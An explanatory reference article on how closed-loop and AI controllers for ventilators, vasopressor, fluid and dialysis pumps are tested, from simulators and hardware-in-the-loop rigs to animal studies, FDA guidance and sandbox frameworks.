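# Testing and Sandboxing AI Connected to Life-Support Equipment Before Open Use

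## Life support, control loops and the stages of testing

Life-support equipment sustains or replaces a vital function, such as a ventilator that breathes for a patient or a pump that delivers a drug to maintain blood pressure. Doctors and nurses normally choose the settings. Since the 1950s engineers have also built controllers that adjust some settings automatically, and researchers are now trying to do the same with artificial intelligence (AI) trained on data. A wrong setting can injure or kill within minutes, so a new system usually undergoes tests on recorded data, simulated patients or animals, and then supervised use on a limited number of patients, before hospitals may use it in ordinary care. Many of the systems tested so far follow fixed rules written by engineers and use no machine learning, which limits how far their results apply to AI trained on data.

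### What the machines control and how fast errors do harm

A ventilator moves gas in and out of the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Its main settings are the fraction of oxygen in the gas, the number of breaths a minute, the volume of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs at the end of a breath (positive end-expiratory pressure, or PEEP) and the driving pressure, the extra pressure that pushes each breath in. Some errors do harm in seconds. Von Platen, Pickerodt and colleagues (2023), in *SOLVe*, disconnected pigs with artificially injured lungs from a ventilator for 15 seconds at a time. In the worst case, blood oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, fell to 63.4% and stayed under the critical limit of 85% for 30 seconds. In a milder case, it recovered 10 seconds after reconnection. A person with healthier lungs would probably have longer.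 Breaths that are too large injure the lungs more slowly, by overstretching the tissue, and saturation can look fine in the meantime.

An oxygen supply enriches the air of a patient who may still be breathing unaided. Too little oxygen has a measurable effect within minutes. *Retinal oximetry measures systemic hypoxia in central nervous system vessels* reports that saturation fell significantly in ten patients with severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) after ten minutes on room air. Too much oxygen can also harm, because some COPD patients then retain carbon dioxide, which at worst leads to coma and death. According to *Continuous remote monitoring of COPD patients*, guidelines for acute care set a saturation target of 88–92% until a blood test, due within an hour, rules out carbon dioxide retention. *Acute Responses to Oxygen Delivery via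 High Flow Nasal Cannula* reports that one hour on extra oxygen significantly raised carbon dioxide in six patients whose levels were already too high.

A vasopressor pump delivers a drug that raises blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. The usual drug, norepinephrine, has such a short half-life that any unwanted change in its flow can be life-threatening, according to *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*. Even replacing an empty syringe carries a risk. *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* (Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues, 2015) followed 411 replacements in a French intensive care unit. Mean arterial pressure fell by a fifth or more within 15 minutes after 12.4% of changes made by nurses by hand and 5.5% of those made automatically by linked pumps. Severe low pressure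 was about equally common in both groups.

A dialysis machine does the work of the kidneys. It draws blood out of the body, cleans it by letting waste pass through a membrane into a fluid called dialysate, removes excess water (ultrafiltration) and returns the blood. According to *Dual-Layer PSO-Enhanced Federated Heterogeneous Data Fusion for Hemodialysis Complication Prediction*, the machine controls the blood flow, usually 200–400 mL a minute, and the dialysate's flow and temperature, while monitoring the dialysate's composition and checking the line for air. *The initial attempt at home hemodialysis in mainland China* reports that one patient fainted from low blood pressure because the ultrafiltration setting was wrong. Overheated dialysate can destroy red blood cells, though *Hemodiafiltration in Dialysis Practice* describes this as rare on modern machines.

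### The control loop

In ordinary care the clinician is the controller. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (Von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) describes how the clinician reads the monitors, compares the readings with a target and changes the ventilator settings. When the clinician is away, the settings stay the same even if the patient gets worse. Closed-loop control gives this task to software. A sensor measures the patient, an algorithm compares the measurement with the target and computes a new setting, and an actuator such as a pump or valve applies it. The next measurement then shows how the patient responded.

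Medical devices have long contained simpler control loops that measure only the machine, such as the one that holds a ventilator's oxygen fraction at the value a clinician selected. Control based on measurements of the patient is called physiological closed-loop control. It has its own international standard, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has issued guidance on it.

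Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, give the rule of one early blood-pressure controller, and it is short enough to work through:

infusion rate (mL/h) = 3 × (10 − error), held between 0 and 60

Here the error is the percentage by which pressure exceeds the target. At the target the pump runs at 30 mL/h. If pressure is 10% too low the rate doubles to 60, and if pressure is 10% too high the pump stops. Most controllers for major surgery and intensive care use a richer rule called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

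dose adjustment = K₁ × (current error) + K₂ × (error accumulated over time) + K₃ × (speed at which the error is changing)

Engineers choose the three constants. The second term corrects a small error that persists, and the third reacts to a trend before the error grows large.

Each term can also go wrong. If the pump is already at its maximum, or the sensor has dropped out, the accumulated error may keep growing and cause an overdose later, which engineers call windup. The trend term can mistake noise for falling pressure. Delay adds to these problems because the algorithm responds to the patient's earlier state. Felippe and colleagues give the delay for the whole loop as two to four minutes with an inflating arm cuff and 10–30 seconds with a pressure line in an artery. The 10–30 second figure cannot include the full effect of norepinephrine, which they say takes three to five minutes.

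More elaborate software does not necessarily handle noisy readings better. Felippe and colleagues describe a two-drug controller called DIVA and a successor, ADIVA, which adjusted the speed of each dose according to the trend in blood pressure. On noisy finger-cuff readings, ADIVA had a median error of 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for DIVA. Both controllers followed fixed rules, so the result is not direct evidence about machine learning. But it means that testing an algorithm alone, on clean readings, can miss a fault that matters at the bedside.

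### Degrees of connection, and where the rules come from

An AI system can connect to such a machine at four levels of autonomy. It may only read the patient's data. It may advise, leaving a clinician to make the change. It may act under supervision, changing the therapy itself while a person watches and can override it. Or it may act alone, with people responding only to alarms. In some designs between advice and action, the system prepares a change and waits for a clinician to confirm it. Felippe and colleagues point out that this wait brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. They also write that human supervision remains essential across current vasopressor systems, so the fourth level is still mostly theoretical.

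Hospitals sort AI in a similar but not identical way. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) uses "human-on-the-loop" for a system that acts first and has staff review some of its actions afterwards. That can work for patient outreach. With a norepinephrine pump, the harm would often occur before the review, so a supervisor has to be able to step in within a minute or two.

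Controllers also differ in where their rules come from, which is separate from how much they are allowed to do. Engineers write the rule for a fixed-rule controller, as in the infusion formula above, while a learned controller uses a rule that machine learning has fitted to data. The older literature is almost entirely about fixed-rule controllers. The 2020 ventilation review covers PID controllers, fuzzy controllers that encode clinicians' if-then rules, predictive controllers that use a model of the patient, and adaptive controllers that retune themselves for each patient. Adaptive controllers count as fixed-rule because engineers wrote the procedure for retuning.

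Testers can use the infusion formula to predict what the pump will do at a given pressure, even if the patient's response remains uncertain. With a learned controller, they mostly have to run it to see what it does, and they have particular reason to worry about patients unlike those in the training data.

### What makes a test environment a sandbox

Some of the necessary tests are too dangerous to run on the real system. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes any autonomous healthcare system as critical and recommends using a stand-in system for tests that could expose people to significant harm. A protected place to run such tests is commonly called a "sandbox", a term from computer security, where sandboxing means running an untrusted program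 with restricted permissions.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), by three researchers at Fujitsu Research of Europe, gives the fullest definition of a sandbox for AI that acts on the physical world. It defines a sandbox as a controlled, instrumented environment, either simulated or in the real world under supervision, where testers can evaluate an AI system at bounded risk. The sandbox needs explicit means of isolating the system, monitoring it, intervening and keeping evidence. The paper writes this as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). The SOLVe pig study, which tested a rule-based ventilator controller, fits the eight parts as follows.

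| Part | Meaning | In the SOLVe study |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The software that adjusts the ventilator settings |
| E | Environment | Three pigs with injured lungs, on a ventilator |
| B | Boundary | Animals only, six hours each, with a clinician in attendance |
| C | Conditions testers can vary | Disconnections, tilting the animal, new carbon dioxide targets |
| M | Monitoring | Saturation, exhaled carbon dioxide, airway pressure and flow, hourly blood samples |
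| I | Interventions | The clinician can change targets, and must approve any move to a wider pressure range |
| A | Evidence kept | Time spent within each target, traces of the disconnections |
| R | Residual risk | Human lungs, ward routines or untested sensor faults may bring out failures the pigs did not |

The scheme is meant to limit what anyone may conclude from a result. Singh and colleagues want every sandbox claim to take one form: in this sandbox, under these assumptions, interventions and measurements, the system had this property over this set of scenarios, with this much uncertainty. Such a claim supports a statement about real use but does not prove it. The assumptions cover how faithfully the environment reproduces what matters in real use, which scenarios it includes, what the instruments can detect, which harms the boundary contains, why results should transfer outside the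 sandbox, and who can audit the evidence. Under the paper's weakest-link rule, a claim is only as strong as its weakest necessary support.

In six-hour SOLVe tests on three pigs, with a clinician present, the controller kept saturation on target almost 80% of the time. The runs included six disconnections in all. The uncertainty is large because there were only three animals, and applying the result to people assumes that pig lungs respond enough like human ones.

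The discipline is useful even with a careful paper. The SOLVe researchers write in their abstract that the system avoided any critical phase of low oxygen and met all its targets more than 75% of the time. Their results include the fall to 63.4%, and in two of the three pigs carbon dioxide was on target for much less time than in the third. In one of those two, the controller could not reach the target because it gave priority to protecting the lungs, a defensible choice that the abstract doesn't mention.

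Benchmarks, simulators and digital twins are often mistaken for sandboxes. A benchmark is a fixed dataset, task and score. It allows fair comparison on a narrow question, but nothing the system does changes the next input. In a simulator, the system's actions do change the next input. *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes one in which Rinehart and coworkers ran a vasopressor controller on 250 simulated cases. The virtual patient, a computer model of physiology, returned new vital signs after each dose. Blood pressure stayed in range 99.5% of the time in stable cases and 88.6% in variable ones. Those figures apply to real patients only to the extent that the model represents them accurately. A digital twin is a model tied to one particular machine or patient through data. That makes it more specific, but a live data link also gives attackers another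 way in.

A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a legal scheme in which a regulator supervises limited testing. The UK and the EU both have versions. Singh and colleagues stress that taking part in one shows that a process was followed but is not technical validation. A regulator can approve a well-documented pilot even if nobody has compared its simulator with a real patient.

### Six stages of testing

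Singh and colleagues arrange testing in six stages. Each stage removes a simplifying assumption of the kind that made earlier tests cheap and safe, and so introduces a new risk.

| Stage | Assumption it relaxes | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | None yet: data, task and score are fixed | Misses whatever arises from interaction |
| Pure simulation | That inputs stay the same whatever the system does | Simulator bias; results may not transfer |
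| Software-in-the-loop | That a prototype behaves like the production software | Unrealistic timing; unsafe network links |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | That devices respond ideally | Failures can reach physical equipment |
| Supervised field trial | That modelled users, surroundings and procedures match real ones | Harm to people; loss of privacy; use beyond the trial's limits |
| Monitoring after release | That assurance ends at release | Alert fatigue; problems noticed and not fixed |

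The fourth stage, hardware-in-the-loop testing, is especially important for life support. The real controller or pump runs in real time against a simulated patient, so testers can see late commands and sticking valves without putting anyone at risk. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (2026) is a recent example. Singh and colleagues ask for network isolation from the third stage on and for physical safeguards, such as emergency stops, from the fourth.

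The stages in the table run from benchmarks to monitoring in real hospitals. Singh and colleagues say that evidence usually strengthens as a system moves through them, but that a later stage is not a better sandbox, because each stage relaxes a different assumption under different containment and so is suited to answering a different question. A hospital trial with 50 patients might never include a sensor that fails during a haemorrhage, whereas a simulator can produce that combination a thousand times. But the simulator cannot show whether a tired nurse will notice the alarm. Singh and colleagues warn against substitution, where a developer offers evidence from one stage to settle a question that belongs to another.

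### Silent mode and three levels of access

The table has no separate row for silent mode, a common hospital test in which the system runs on live patient data but its outputs neither reach the clinicians nor act on the patient. *The silent trial* (2022) shows why hospitals use it, although the model tested was not for life support but for predicting kidney obstruction in infants. On live patients, the model's AUC, a measure of how well it separates cases from non-cases, dropped from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After corrections, the AUC rose to 0.85–0.91. Practice still varies a great deal, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) describes the method as not yet standardised.

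Silent mode can't fully test a controller because it leaves the loop open. The patient's next reading reflects what the clinician did, so the test can show that the software would have chosen a different dose but not what that dose would have done. Poursoltan and colleagues similarly argue that silent mode can establish the local accuracy of hospital AI generally, but that finding out whether acting on the output helps patients requires a study in which someone acts on it.

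This reference uses three further terms, which have no legal standing, to describe how far a system may affect patients. In restricted use, the system cannot affect any patient. This stage covers benchmarks, simulation, hardware tests, animal studies and silent mode. In semi-restricted use, such as a hospital trial, the system can affect patients, but there are limits on who is involved, where and how the system is used, and who supervises it. Open use is ordinary use within the product's approved purpose.

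These levels are independent of the degrees of connection. An advisory system may be in open use while a fully automatic one has only been tested in a simulator. Poursoltan and colleagues do not regard greater automation as the natural end point. Open use also covers only the approved purpose. If a ventilator controller is approved for adults, trying it on newborns would mean going back to restricted testing.

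## The FDA's tests for closed-loop devices, worked on a fluid-infusion controller

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes how to test closed-loop medical devices, which measure something in the patient and adjust the therapy automatically. These include ventilators, dialysis machines and pumps that control blood pressure. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. It explains what to include in an application to sell a device, and the agency writes that much of it can also support an application to test one on patients.

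Researchers at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research in Texas have taken controllers through much of the same sequence, from a benchtop rig in 2022 to live pigs in 2024. The controllers give fluid to casualties who are losing blood, and are meant for places with too few medics to watch every patient. Fluid refills the circulation and raises blood pressure. Too little leaves the organs short of oxygen, while too much can dislodge clots, restart the bleeding and overload the heart and lungs. The fluid controllers all follow fixed rules, but in 2026 the institute also tested a learned controller for a vasopressor. The institute's papers are research reports, not applications to the FDA, so they are not required to include every test.

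### Hazards from the patient, the device and the user

The FDA's list of hazards starts with the patient. Two people can respond differently to the same dose, one person's response can change within the hour, and other treatments can disturb it. All of this happens in bleeding patients. In the Army's pigs, whole blood raised blood pressure linearly, but crystalloid, a salt solution, had less and less effect as pressure rose, probably because more of it leaked into the tissues. Manufacturers should also document how the device's method differs from ordinary care. The FDA's example is a device that acts on one measurement where clinicians would assess the whole patient. The Army's controllers do this, since they act on mean arterial pressure alone.

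Device hazards include noisy or slow sensors, lost connections, cyberattacks and a pump that doesn't deliver what the algorithm specified. A part that works well by itself may not be good enough in a closed loop. A nurse who sees an odd pressure reading can check the patient and measure again, but a controller may already have changed the dose. For parts bought from other companies, the FDA wants manufacturers to check recalls and adverse-event reports and to keep watching for design changes.

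Users who supervise a reliable machine may check it less often, trust it without verifying, lose track of the patient's condition and eventually lose the skill to take over. The FDA accepts that these errors are not always predictable until staff use the device in realistic conditions, so it recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults. Staff can rehearse some of these responses earlier, with the real device connected to a simulated patient. If the instructions rely on a user to notice an emergency and step in, the agency wants test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard.

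### Limits and fallback modes outside the main rule

A very simple controller shows why the main rule needs protection around it. Snider, Berard and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-in-Loop Comparison of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers*, tested a decision table with a target of 65 mmHg. In rounded figures, the aggressive version was:

| Measured mean arterial pressure | Infusion rate |
|---|---|
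| 55 mmHg or less | 500 mL a minute |
| 55 to 62 mmHg | 330 mL a minute |
| 62 to 65 mmHg | 165 mL a minute |
| Above 65 mmHg | None |

If the pressure line comes loose and the monitor reads zero, the table, taken literally, sets the maximum rate of 5 litres in ten minutes, because zero is below 55. A frozen reading could be worse because it looks normal. If the signal sticks at 60, the pump runs at 330 mL a minute until the fault ends, whatever the patient's real pressure.

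The FDA recommends several protections against this kind of failure. Entry criteria stop automatic mode from starting until the device has enough information about the patient. Delivery limits can cap the rate, how fast the rate changes, and the total over time, counting what the patient has received but not yet responded to. For fluid, a cap on total volume matters most because even a modest rate can overload a patient over two hours.

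When the device detects a fault, it should enter a fallback mode. In the FDA's example, the device responds to a disconnected sensor by alerting the user and continuing the drug at a predetermined rate. That rate is hard to choose for a bleeding patient. Stopping the fluid lets blood pressure fall if the bleeding continues, but continuing it may overload the patient if the bleeding has stopped. The right choice depends partly on how soon somebody can reach the bedside, and the FDA asks designers to account for the user's reaction time. It also asks that the fallback mode not hinder a person taking over. When the device leaves automatic mode, it should show the recent vital signs, the amount delivered and the reason for the switch.

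A log should record the loop's variables, mode changes and clinicians' interventions so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Alarms also need testing, partly because a loop that works well can keep them from sounding. If a patient under manual care bleeds internally, the pressure falls and the monitor's alarm sounds. A closed-loop controller would raise the infusion rate and hold the pressure at 65, so the alarm would not sound and only the pump would show that the patient was getting worse. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past delivery, with alarms where necessary, and warning the user when the pump has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected.

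*Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* warns that too much vasopressor can produce an acceptable blood pressure while the heart moves less blood because it is pumping against tighter vessels. A high dose would be a clue, but staff would need some measure of blood flow to see the decline itself.

Many of these recommendations refer to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing physiological closed-loop controllers. According to the FDA, its clauses cover hazards, usability, alarms, logging, fallback modes, the equipment's specifications, and analysis of disturbances that could upset the loop. Manufacturers also have to specify how quickly the loop reaches a new target, how far it overshoots, how long it takes to settle, and what error remains. The FDA recommends following the standard or an equivalent method.

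The FDA calls for both verification, which shows that a device meets specifications like these, and validation, which shows that the specified design meets users' needs and its intended use. A fluid controller that reaches 65 mmHg in two minutes may pass verification, but it should fail validation if some patients can't reach 65 without dangerous amounts of fluid.

### Mathematical tests and virtual patients

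Mathematical testing takes the fewest resources. If engineers can describe the patient's response with an equation, they can calculate how much stronger or slower that response could become before the loop starts to oscillate out of control. Control engineers call these allowances the gain margin and the phase margin. The usual methods assume a linear response, in which twice the dose has twice the effect. The Army's pigs responded roughly this way to whole blood, but not to crystalloid. The FDA accepts such analysis if the manufacturer explains what the simplifications leave out and how the safety features make up for it.

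Fully virtual testing simulates the patient, sensor, algorithm and pump together. The FDA says these tests can supplement animal or clinical studies or be an alternative to them, and a diabetes simulator has already replaced animal tests for one kind of controller.

The patient model used for these tests will generally differ from the one used to design the controller. A designer may want a simple equation with one input and one output to keep the tuning manageable. The FDA expects an evaluation model to be able to include more of the body's responses, other treatments and interactions between organs. Testing a controller on its design model can hide its failures. For example, if engineers assume that every 100 mL of fluid raises pressure by 5 mmHg and tune a controller to match, it will probably do very well when tested on the same equation, but they won't learn how it treats a patient whose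 pressure has stopped responding to fluid.

A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. The FDA refers manufacturers to V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, for judging a model's credibility. Manufacturers first verify the model by checking its calculations for numerical errors. They then validate it by comparing its predictions with experimental or clinical data that were not used to build it. They also have to estimate how uncertainty and differences between patients affect the results.

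All of this relates to the model's "context of use", the particular job it does in the test. If the validation data came from animals, the manufacturer should assess whether the model can predict a human response. A model might therefore be credible enough to show whether a controller oscillates when readings arrive slowly, but not nearly credible enough to predict when fluid will collect in the lungs.

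### The Army's hardware-in-the-loop rig

*An Automated Hardware-in-Loop Testbed for Evaluating Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers* (Snider, Berard and colleagues, 2022) describes the institute's rig, in which the controller sets the speed of a real infusion pump. A pulsing pump circulates tap water through a loop of tubing, and another pump removes water to imitate blood loss and urine output. A pressure sensor of the kind used on patients feeds an ordinary hospital monitor, and a computer averages the signal over five seconds.

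The shape of a vessel simulates the patient's response to fluid. Pressure at the bottom of a column of water depends on its height, so the researchers could choose a shape that makes pressure rise with volume as it did in pigs. They used a straight cylinder to match data from 12 pigs given whole blood, and a funnel with curved walls, in which each extra millilitre raises the level by less, to match data from nine given crystalloid. Other versions represent animals that respond more or less strongly. A valve can narrow the tubing to raise pressure by about 15 mmHg, as a dose of vasopressor would.

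The simulated bleeding depends on the pressure:

bleeding rate = mean arterial pressure × haemorrhage factor

At the more severe of the two main settings, the rig loses 120 mL a minute at 68 mmHg and therefore about 71 mL a minute at 40 mmHg. The factor relating loss to pressure falls over time as clots form. If the controller raises the pressure above 70 mmHg, the factor rises again, as if a clot had come loose, and the rig loses fluid faster.

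Each run took the controller through four scenarios, with a target pressure of 68 mmHg. In the first, it had to raise pressure from 40 mmHg with simulated whole blood. The second was a sudden haemorrhage, like that from a slipped tourniquet. The third repeated the haemorrhage and added a vasopressor effect that vanished after ten minutes. In the fourth, the controller could give only simulated crystalloid to a patient whose blood no longer clotted.

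Snider and colleagues scored the results with 12 measures, several of them built on one formula:

performance error (%) = 100 × (measured pressure − target) ÷ target

A reading of 61.2 mmHg against a target of 68 gives an error of −10%. The median of these errors shows whether pressure tends to be too high or too low. It can be close to zero even if pressure swings widely in both directions, so the researchers also took the median size of the errors, ignoring their sign. They also measured overshoot, the time spent within 5 mmHg of the target and the volume infused for each unit lost.

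They also added up the pressure shortfall over time, as a stand-in for the oxygen the organs missed. By that measure, ten minutes at 10% below target counts the same as two minutes at 50% below, though a patient might not experience them as equal.

The controller was a decision table that Marques, Ford and colleagues had tested in sheep (*Automated closed-loop resuscitation of multiple hemorrhages*, 2017). It originally adjusted the infusion every 120 seconds, and on the rig it repeatedly overshot the target and restarted the bleeding. This did not happen when the researchers let it adjust every five seconds. In the last scenario with severe bleeding, neither version reached the target, because the patient lost fluid faster than the controller replaced it.

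The FDA warns that if a clinical study tested a rule with hourly adjustments and the device makes them more often, the manufacturer should examine how the difference affects safety. Here the faster version did better in bench tests, but the sheep evidence comes from the slower one.

Later in 2022 the group compared four kinds of controller on the rig, each with an aggressive and a cautious tuning. The controllers were decision tables, two kinds of fuzzy controller, and PID controllers developed in *Evaluation of a Proportional–Integral–Derivative Controller for Hemorrhage Resuscitation* (2022). In the hardest scenario, with bleeding that grew to 140 mL a minute, four of the eight versions stayed near the target less than 20% of the time, while the other four did so more than 70% of the time. Aggressive tuning generally helped in that scenario, but it tended to cause overshoot once the bleeding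 had stopped.

Snider and colleagues combined the measures into overall scores and chose an aggressive fuzzy controller that used both the pressure and its trend. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best way for pressure to recover in each kind of haemorrhage, and that other scoring formulas might rank a different controller first. They also did not compare any controller with a human operator.

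### Turning the bench into a sandbox

The rig provides a substitute for the patient, the hardest part of such a bench to build. Its sensor and pump can add delays, which the FDA asks testers to measure and allow for. But Snider and colleagues describe no isolated network, emergency stop or sensor-dropout test, all of which a bench would need if it were meant to contain a less predictable controller.

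Network isolation prevents test commands from reaching a pump on a ward. In the Army rig, one computer ran both the controller and the simulated bleeding. Using two computers would be better, because testers could then crash the controller while the simulated patient kept bleeding, and see whether the pump stopped, continued at its last rate or sounded an alarm.

Hard limits also work best in a separate unit between the controller and the pump. This unit would check every command against a maximum rate, total volume and speed of change, and would reject commands that arrive too late. Its checks don't depend on how the controller computes its commands, which makes it useful for learned controllers. Testers can check the unit by replacing the controller with a deliberately bad one that always commands 500 mL a minute.

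In tests with tap water, the emergency stop should cut power to the pump directly, without relying on the software under test. At a bedside, suddenly stopping a vasopressor could be dangerous, so the emergency control there should instead return control to a person, with the pump running at a known rate.

Testers can then introduce disturbances, because a controller that scores well on all 12 of the rig's measures could still fail under every one of them. The disturbances the FDA names include sensor noise, sensor dropout, actuator failure and changes in other treatments. For a pressure sensor, testers might make the signal disappear, drop to zero, freeze or drift slowly upward. The useful results are how long the device took to detect the problem, how much fluid it gave in the meantime and whether the user managed to take over.

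### What the pigs showed

The institute next used the rig to tune an adaptive controller, which estimates how strongly the patient is responding and adjusts the infusion to suit. Like other adaptive controllers, it counts as fixed-rule. The main calculation is roughly:

infusion rate = desired rise in pressure per minute ÷ rise in pressure per millilitre

The researchers chose a target pressure rise of 6 mmHg a minute. The controller gives fluid faster when the previous fluid raised pressure less. If 100 mL has just raised pressure by 5 mmHg, the controller gives 120 mL a minute. If the same 100 mL raises pressure by only 1 mmHg, the formula results in 600 mL a minute, before any limit applies.

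*In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2024) describes the controller's first use on live animals. Three of the 15 anaesthetised pigs died during the initial blood loss, before the controller took over, and the researchers suspected that a heart catheter was the cause. In the other 12, the controller reached the target pressure with whole blood in an average of two minutes, then maintained pressure with crystalloid for two hours. The researchers then drew blood a second time and restarted the controller with crystalloid alone. Reaching the target this way took an average of 4.3 minutes and needed much faster infusion.

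Both rounds went well by the controller's own standard, but some pigs in the second round could not reach 65 mmHg without excessive fluid. The controller had no rule for this and, according to the paper, would have continued infusing. The study protocol guarded against this by calling for a lower target when pressure in the large veins near the heart reached 15 mmHg, a sign of overfilling. One pig had a cardiac event during rapid crystalloid infusion, but it had already been through two haemorrhages, so the fluid may not have been the only cause.

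Bench testing could not have revealed this danger, because adding water to the vessel always raises its level, and the rig has no heart to fail or lungs to fill with fluid.

The second round also shows that a steady vital sign can hide other changes, both bad and good. Average pressure stayed close to target while crystalloid diluted the blood, cutting the share of red cells to 69% of its level before resuscitation. Lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, cleared faster than in the first round.

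Anaesthesia also complicated the animal tests. A national shortage of ketamine forced the researchers to use other drugs for some animals, and lactate rose about twice as fast under ketamine as under isoflurane during the first haemorrhage. Blood pressure and the response to fluid shifted when staff adjusted the anaesthetic. The controller had never been tested against this disturbance because the rig did not simulate changes in anaesthetic.

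The animal study was easier than the bench test in one respect, because overshooting the target pressure could not restart the bleeding, at least not in the same way. With whole blood, the controller overshot by 14.4% on average, to about 74 mmHg, which would have restarted the bleeding on the original rig. The pigs had lost blood through a catheter and a pump, and the researchers stopped the withdrawal before treatment began. Snider and colleagues argue that overshoot matters less than low pressure in haemorrhagic shock, and they introduced a score that excludes overshoot. This raised the controller's result in the first round from 78% to 93%. The change is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier rig, which they had designed to penalise overshoot. Testing the controller on an animal with an open wound would better show which view is right.

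Field medics rarely have a pressure line in an artery, so in a second study, *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, Rodgers, Berard and colleagues (2024) tested whether the controllers could work with less information. They gave the controllers one reading a minute, as an arm cuff might. On the bench rig, both controllers oscillated around the target. The researchers fixed this by extending a line through the last two readings to estimate the pressure every 15 seconds until the next reading. The bench test succeeded in exposing this timing fault before it put any animal at risk.

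With the correction, the adaptive controller and a fuzzy controller treated five pigs each. They kept blood pressure within 5 mmHg of the target for 83% and 91% of the hour, respectively. But both took their once-a-minute readings from an accurate line in the artery instead of a real cuff. A cuff tested alongside on the pigs' tails did much worse, returning no reading 28% of the time, mostly when pressure was low and the controller would need one. A cuff on a human arm may be more accurate, though Rodgers and colleagues expect low pressure to remain a problem.

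The researchers also tried replacing the cuff with a neural network that estimated blood pressure from a light sensor that follows the pulse. The network produced an estimate for every segment of data from both test pigs. Its estimates were within 10 mmHg of the true pressure 90.6% of the time in one pig and 23.7% of the time in the other.

In a closed loop, that constant output could be more dangerous than the cuff's gaps, because a plausible wrong number may not trigger the fallback mode that a missing reading can. A device using such an estimator would need a separate check on the estimator's accuracy, and fault tests that include misleading signals as well as missing ones. The network did not control any infusion. *Machine Learning Prediction of Mean Arterial Pressure from the Photoplethysmography Waveform* continues the work with data from two studies of 12 pigs each.

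### Learned controllers and the limits of the guidance

The institute tested its learned vasopressor controller on a rig to which Berard, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a vasopressor control module for testing hemorrhagic shock resuscitation controllers*, had added a module that imitates the drug's effect. They did this partly to avoid designing controllers mainly through large-animal studies. The controller combines fuzzy rules with a neural network that fits those rules to data from pigs. It calculates a dose from the pressure error and how fast that error is changing.

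The developers gave the learned part only partial control of the dose. A separate calculation scales each change according to the distance from the target, and a bounded multiplier keeps the change from becoming too large or too small. This follows the principle of placing limits outside the algorithm, but the limits are still software in the same controller and might not survive a crash.

They also depend on how staff prepare the drug. The controller treats millilitres a minute as the dose, which is correct only at the concentration in its training data, 4 micrograms per millilitre. If someone prepared a solution twice as strong, every permitted rate would deliver twice the drug. The researchers recognise the problem and suggest changing the units.

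On the rig, the cautious version of the learned controller had the best combined score of ten versions, ahead of a fuzzy controller whose rules engineers had written by hand. According to *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, the cautious version overshot the target by no more than about 0.5% from any of three starting pressures. This is promising for a learned controller, but it was run only once from each starting pressure, for 30 minutes, with a slow bleed and no added fluid.

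The test was also less independent than it looks. Both the controller and the rig's imitation of the drug came from the institute's pig experiments, so they may share the same flaws. The paper describes validation on animal studies left out of training, which is difficult to reconcile with its statement that the researchers used all available datasets for both training and validation. The rig raises pressure by narrowing a tube, so it does not reproduce changes in the heart's output and could not have shown whether the winning controller was producing a good pressure while leaving blood flow poor.

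The FDA guidance gives limited help with such a system. The agency says it does not intend to make specific recommendations on machine learning in the document, and advises developers to discuss their design and test plan with the agency before they apply. It does ask manufacturers to describe the model, its settings and the training process, and to explain which patients the data came from, how they collected and labelled it, and how they divided it between training and testing. It also asks them to show that those patients represent the people who will receive the treatment. The Army's learned controller is far from meeting that last request for injured humans, since its data came from young, anaesthetised pigs weighing about 40 kg.

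The guidance sets no minimum amount of training data and requires no test for unfamiliar patients. It also makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies, because devices and their risks vary so much. The FDA refers developers to its general guidance on trials and offers to discuss individual plans. A manufacturer that follows the bench and animal recommendations closely may still have to negotiate how many patients to treat first, what to compare the device with and when a supervisor may leave the bedside.

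The FDA's broader draft guidance on medical devices with AI functions, published in January 2025, could fill part of the machine-learning gap. It covers applications to sell such devices as well as their design, development, deployment and maintenance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority group, so the guidance was still a draft when the agency drew up that list. The agenda does not show whether a final version followed in 2026. The FDA has finished a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on planned changes to AI software after approval.

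## The diabetes simulator that replaced animal tests

People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies have stopped making insulin, can wear a pump that delivers the hormone, which lowers blood glucose. The pump is used in daily life rather than intensive care, but too much insulin can cause seizures, coma and death. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator in place of animal studies for algorithms that set the dose automatically. Developers could then use simulated evidence to take a potentially lethal closed-loop system as far as its first human trial. The controllers in those early tests followed fixed rules.

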